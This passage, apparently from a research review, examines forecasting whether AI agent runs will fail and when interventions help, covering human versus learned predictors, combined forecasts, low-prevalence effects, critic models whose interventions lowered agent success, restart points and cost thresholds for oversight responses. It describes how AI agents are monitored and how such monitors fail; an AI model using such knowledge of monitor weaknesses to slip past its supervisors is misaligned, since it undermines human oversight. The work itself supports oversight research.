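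The test would also need to be fairly large. Suppose it used 30 tasks with ten runs each, and half the runs of every task failed. Someone who guessed would typically get a within-task AUROC within about 0.035 of 0.5, so the test could reliably detect a true AUROC of about 0.60 but not 0.55. If each forecast took five minutes, judging all 300 runs once would take 25 hours. This is presumably why Barkan and colleagues didn't test people. They say doing so would have been far more expensive for long coding tasks than for trivia questions. In research they cite on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, language models were about as good as people, or better, at telling which of their own answers would be right.

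The results should include the within-task AUROC and Brier score for people, predictors and combined forecasts. They should also include lead time, as well as sensitivity and false-alarm rates at thresholds the researchers chose beforehand. When a run can still recover, the number of steps an early stop would have saved is also useful.

Finally, the researchers could restart the agent several times from each cutoff, as Rogers and colleagues did with their simulated robot. If half of the restarts succeed, no forecaster could have known at the cutoff how the original run would end. The restarts would show how much of a poor score is the forecaster's fault.

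The existing studies of software agents each cover only part of this design. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied repeated runs but had no human forecasters. Kaddour and colleagues studied forecasts at several cutoffs but had only one run per task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people, but neither asked them to predict failures during a run nor compared them with a learned predictor.

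### Combining human and model forecasts

Even if predictors are better than people, a person's forecast may still be useful. Suppose a predictor gives a 50% chance of failure for each of ten runs, half of which fail. Its Brier score is 0.25. An operator who is certain every time but right about only seven of the ten runs has a worse score, 0.30. Moving the predictor's forecast 40% of the way towards the operator's gives a 70% chance of failure when the operator predicts failure and 30% otherwise. The combined forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than either alone.

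More generally, let $g$ be the predictor's stated probability, $f$ the operator's and $y$ the outcome. The combined forecast is $g+\lambda(f-g)$, and the best weight is

$$\lambda = -\frac{E[(f-g)(g-y)]}{E[(f-g)^2]}.$$

The numerator measures whether the operator tends to disagree with the predictor in the right direction. An operator who notices some of the predictor's errors can improve the forecast, even if they make more mistakes overall than an operator who always agrees with the predictor and so adds nothing.

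Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found this effect in forecasts of world events. They used 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a group of people or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but adding the models' forecasts to them improved the score by 3.35%. The models made larger corrections when fewer people had contributed to the existing forecast.

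The benefit roughly halved when the language model saw the existing forecast before making its own. If people behave the same way, a system should ask the user for a forecast before showing them the predictor's score.

A system that combines a predictor's forecast with a person's should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The method in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) combines a model's probabilities with a person's record of right and wrong predictions, and assumes that the two forecasts are independent. Suppose the predictor gives a 40% chance of failure, and the operator says "will fail", which they do before 60% of failures and 30% of successes. Under the independence assumption, the operator's answer doubles the odds of failure and raises the probability to 57%. But if both forecasters are just recognising that the task is hard, the operator's answer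 adds nothing and the probability should stay at 40%. A system can avoid this mistake by using past runs in which it recorded both forecasts to learn how much weight to give each.

People and models are most likely to improve each other's predictions when they detect different things. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) compared how well people and a model predicted what characters in a simple game would do next. People did better when the character was pursuing a goal, and the model did better when the character was repeating a routine. Similarly, an automatic predictor might detect that a software agent is stuck in a loop, while a user might notice that the agent has misunderstood the request.

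It also matters whether each forecaster can tell when they are likely to be right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which a less accurate model makes a better partner for a person because its confidence better indicates when it is correct. The example assumes that the person's confidence is perfectly calibrated, which was not true of the programmers who were almost as confident in faulty code as in working code.

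Many systems show the person the model's output and let them decide, which often works badly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Those experiments covered many kinds of decision, but they are a good reason to compare a fixed formula for combining failure forecasts with leaving the final judgement to the user.

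## When acting on a failure forecast does more good than harm

Acting on a failure forecast can save a run that was about to fail or ruin one that was going well. Which is more likely depends on how accurate the forecast is, how often the agent fails, how well the intervention works and how much time is left.

### When failures are rare

In Kandul and colleagues' study, when students knew that an AI was flying and predicted that it would fail to land, about 48% of those predictions were correct. For comparison, 40% of all the AI's landings failed.

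Most agents that people rely on fail less often than that. If 1% of runs fail, 10,000 runs contain 100 failures and 9,900 successes. A forecaster with the students' sensitivity of 54.2% and false-alarm rate of 38.4% would correctly flag 54 of the failures and wrongly flag about 3,800 of the successes. Precision would be 1.4%, with about 70 false alarms for each correct flag.

This calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same when failures become rare, and they probably wouldn't. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to say they had found one. They missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell targets from everything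 else didn't reliably change. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target was cut from 50% to 1%.

The shift was larger when people got feedback after every search, perhaps because they kept learning that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time may do the opposite and stretch a rare category to include more things. Shifts also tended to be larger in small studies, so the average may be too high.

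Forecasters who predicted failure less often wouldn't have much better precision. Suppose the students' false-alarm rate fell to 10% while their ability to tell good landings from bad ones stayed the same. Under the standard model of such judgements, they would flag only 19% of the failures. With a 1% failure rate, precision would be 1.9%, which is still more than 50 false alarms for each correct warning.

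Searching an X-ray is also quite different from supervising an agent. The closest evidence on supervision is an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, where people monitoring an automated system noticed more of its failures when it was less reliable. Inattention may be one reason people miss more of a reliable system's failures. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

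### Rescued and spoiled runs

A precision of 1.4% sounds useless, but it could be good enough if false alarms did almost no harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when stepping in helps. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail if left alone. Stepping in rescues a share $r$ of those runs and spoils a share $d$ of the runs that would have succeeded. The success rate then changes by

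$$pr-(1-p)d.$$

This is positive when $pr+pd>d$, or

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

If an intervention rescues half of the failing runs and spoils a tenth of the successful ones, it does more good than harm only when the chance of failure is above 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Intervening in every run therefore helps on balance only if the agent fails in more than about 17% of runs.

A forecaster can improve on this by choosing which runs to interrupt. Let $s$ be the forecaster's sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If the response works equally well on flagged and unflagged runs, the success rate changes by

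$$psr-(1-p)fd.$$

Dividing by the share of runs flagged gives the earlier condition with precision in place of the failure rate, so acting on a "will fail" forecast helps when precision exceeds $d/(r+d)$.

The table applies this to 1,000 runs, using the students' error rates and the same invented intervention:

| Runs that would fail | Net change in successes if someone intervenes in every run | Net change if they intervene only in flagged runs |
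|---|---|---|
| 10 | −94 | −35 |
| 150 | −10 | +8 |
| 400 | +140 | +85 |

With 150 failures, intervening every time would do more harm than good, but intervening only when this weak forecast predicts failure would help slightly, rescuing about 41 runs and spoiling 33. With 400 failures, the person would do better to ignore the forecast and intervene every time, because even the unflagged runs fail 33% of the time, well above the 17% threshold. In this example, the forecast should change what the person does only if the agent's failure rate is between about 12% and 21%.

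### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues tested interventions on three language-model agents. A small language model, called a critic, read each agent's steps and predicted whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training, although this pooled figure may partly reflect the critic recognising hard tasks.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. It could do this up to three times per run. The researchers tried both responses with and without correcting the critic's overconfidence. The table shows each agent's success rate without interventions, followed by its rate under the best of the four combinations:

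| Agent | HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | GAIA (research tasks with tools) | ALFWorld (simulated household chores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, the same critic made no difference to one agent's performance but lowered another's by about 26 percentage points. Interventions helped only on the household chores, where the agents nearly always failed, and only Qwen's gain of 2.8 points there was clearly larger than chance would explain.

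The critic's high AUROC did little to improve the timing of its interventions. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen answered 51% of questions correctly with the critic's interventions, 49% with equally frequent interventions that didn't use the critic's forecasts, and 57% with no interventions.

In every spoiled run, the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps. For example, one agent immediately identified the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, and the agent began searching and used up its steps without giving an answer. Interventions raised the share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax never answered from 3.3% to 46.1%.

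Even a perfect predictor wouldn't have helped much. If the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the three agents' success rates on HotPotQA would have risen by 4.0 to 7.7 points. With no false alarms, the gain is $pr$, the failure rate times the share of failing runs rescued, so these figures imply that the interventions rescued only 11–18% of failing runs. Running each agent twice and always picking the better result would have raised success rates by 6.7 to 11 points.

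Before using such a system, Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without interventions to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$. In their pilot on the household chores, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and interventions rescued 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of successful ones. The failure rate was therefore just above the threshold of 82%, and the pilot correctly predicted a small benefit. However, at an 11% success rate, 50 tasks include only five or six successes, so the estimate of how many successes the interventions spoil is very rough.

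The formula only tallies outcomes, so it must hold for the runs used to measure $r$ and $d$. Testing it requires checking whether estimates from a pilot hold for later runs. Some of the paper's totals are also hard to reconcile. It lists 58 rescued runs and 13 spoiled ones for GLM on HotPotQA and GAIA, which should have clearly raised GLM's success rate, but the rate didn't rise on either benchmark.

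### A better response to the same alarm

The rescue rate depends heavily on what happens after the alarm. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped a coding agent's run when a predictor forecast failure, then started a new one. The agent solved 66.6% of its tasks without interruptions and 66.8% when it restarted from scratch. With the same alarms, it solved 71.8% when it could also inspect the code changes from the stopped run and choose whether to use them.

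A false alarm also does fairly little harm when it triggers a restart, since the new run may succeed too. Wang and colleagues therefore set the predictor to flag up to 25% of successful runs when it triggered a restart, but only about 5% when it stopped runs permanently to save computation.

Some failures are also much easier to fix than others. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, gave a small model error messages and let it try again. On one set of reading questions, this fixed 76.9% of failures that had left a visible error but 1.3% of those that hadn't. One predictor could therefore be much more useful than another with the same precision, depending on which kind of failure each flags.

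Sometimes nobody responds to a detected fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In a third of these runs, something in the system detected a fault, but no response removed it.

### How long one can wait

Forecasts tend to improve during a run, while the chance of rescuing it falls. Rogers and colleagues measured both for their simulated robot arm, using saved states from 51 failed runs to estimate the chance of recovery. The predictor's AUROC rose from 0.68 in the first 80 steps to 0.75 around steps 240–319, but by then the robot was less likely to recover. Someone who waits for a more reliable forecast may therefore wait until the run can no longer be rescued.

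The point of no return is hard to locate precisely. Rogers and colleagues ran only about four continuations from each saved state, and if one of four succeeds, the true chance of recovery could be from about 5% to 70%. Late continuations may also fail only because they run out of steps. Continuations with fewer than 100 steps left succeeded 0.2% of the time, so Rogers and colleagues excluded points of no return after step 420 when they compared failures with successes.

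Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, similarly restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed. The largest drop in success rate typically came 28% of the way through a run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps after that. In 35 of the runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first change to the code. At the step where it occurred, the agent usually did something ordinary, such as reading a file, and then adopted a wrong explanation of the bug.

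Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the best measured point would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting where an AI judge identified the first mistake would lower the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because judges also found mistakes in successful runs. The two newest judges each found mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs. Measuring the best restart point took about 330 continuations per run, so one couldn't do it while an agent is working.

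Information from the user also has to come early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that clarifying an essential part of an agent's goal significantly improved its results only when the clarification came in roughly the first 30% of a run.

These results favour acting early, but many errors need no response. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that agents using computers and websites fixed 725 of 1,403 errors by themselves, typically in two or three steps. A user who predicts failure at the first wrong click will therefore often be wrong, and could learn a lot by watching a few more steps.

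Duan and colleagues didn't test any interventions, so we don't know whether waiting would have led to more successes than helping. But waiting is clearly a bad idea if the agent's next step is to send a payment.

### Matching the response to the forecast

The right alarm threshold depends on how disruptive the response is. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 runs by Rogers and colleagues' robot would fail, which is close to the rate in their tests. Suppose also that a response rescues half of the failing runs flagged before the point of no return. A gentle response spoils 5% of the successful runs it interrupts, and a drastic one spoils 80%. The alarm rates below are from the study, and the effects of the two responses are invented:

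| Alarm when predicted failure probability reaches | Failing runs flagged in time | Successful runs flagged | Net gain, gentle response | Net gain, drastic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 440 | 320 | +204 | −36 |
| 0.7 | 275 | 125 | +131 | +38 |
| 0.9 | 165 | 70 | +79 | +27 |

The most sensitive alarm is the best one when the response is gentle, despite its 320 false alarms, but it does more harm than good when the response is drastic.

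So far, a rescued run and a spoiled run have counted equally. If preventing a failure matters $k$ times as much as losing a success, the threshold becomes $d/(kr+d)$. For the earlier intervention, which rescues half of failing runs and spoils a tenth of successful ones, the threshold falls from 17% to 2% when $k$ rises from 1 to 10. With the students' error rates and a 1% failure rate, that intervention would be justified only if $k$ were above about 14.

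A supervisor usually has several possible responses. Imagine an agent that books flights, and a wrong booking that costs $200. In this invented example, each response costs the same whether or not the agent was about to fail:

| Response | Cost | Share of wrong bookings prevented | Worth doing if the chance of failure is above | Best choice if the chance of failure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | $0.50 | 20% | 1.25% | 1.25–3.3% |
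| Pause and check | $2.50 | 50% | 2.5% | 3.3–12.5% |
| Hand over to a person | $10 | 80% | 6.25% | 12.5–37.5% |
| Stop completely and book by hand | $25 | 100% | 12.5% | Above 37.5% |

The threshold in the fourth column is the cost divided by the expected saving from a failing run. For a pause, that is $2.50 divided by half of $200, or 2.5%. The last column compares the responses with each other. At a 15% chance of failure, stopping is better than doing nothing, but handing over is better still.

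The most drastic response, a full stop, isn't always the safest. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision, and a robot arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame may start a fire. In such cases, a handover or a slower, planned stop may be justified at a lower predicted chance of failure than a full stop.

If a failure would do little harm and the agent can try again, it may be best to let the run finish. In a replay of recorded runs, Jin and colleagues compared giving a model extra help on every task with helping only after a first attempt had failed. Waiting reduced the number of spoiled tasks from 2.20 to 0.87 per 100 and slightly increased the number solved, but it used 68% more tokens because the first attempt had to run to the end.

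Even a forecast as weak as the students' could be useful for booking flights. If the agent fails 1% of the time, watching an average run more closely isn't worth the 50 cents it costs. After a "will fail" forecast, the chance of failure is 1.4%, which is just enough to justify closer watching, though the expected gain after that cost is only about six cents. Justifying a pause would take four such forecasts in a row, and their errors would have to be independent. They probably wouldn't be if one person made all four forecasts while watching the same run, so closer watching would have to turn up new evidence, such as the wrong date on the booking page.
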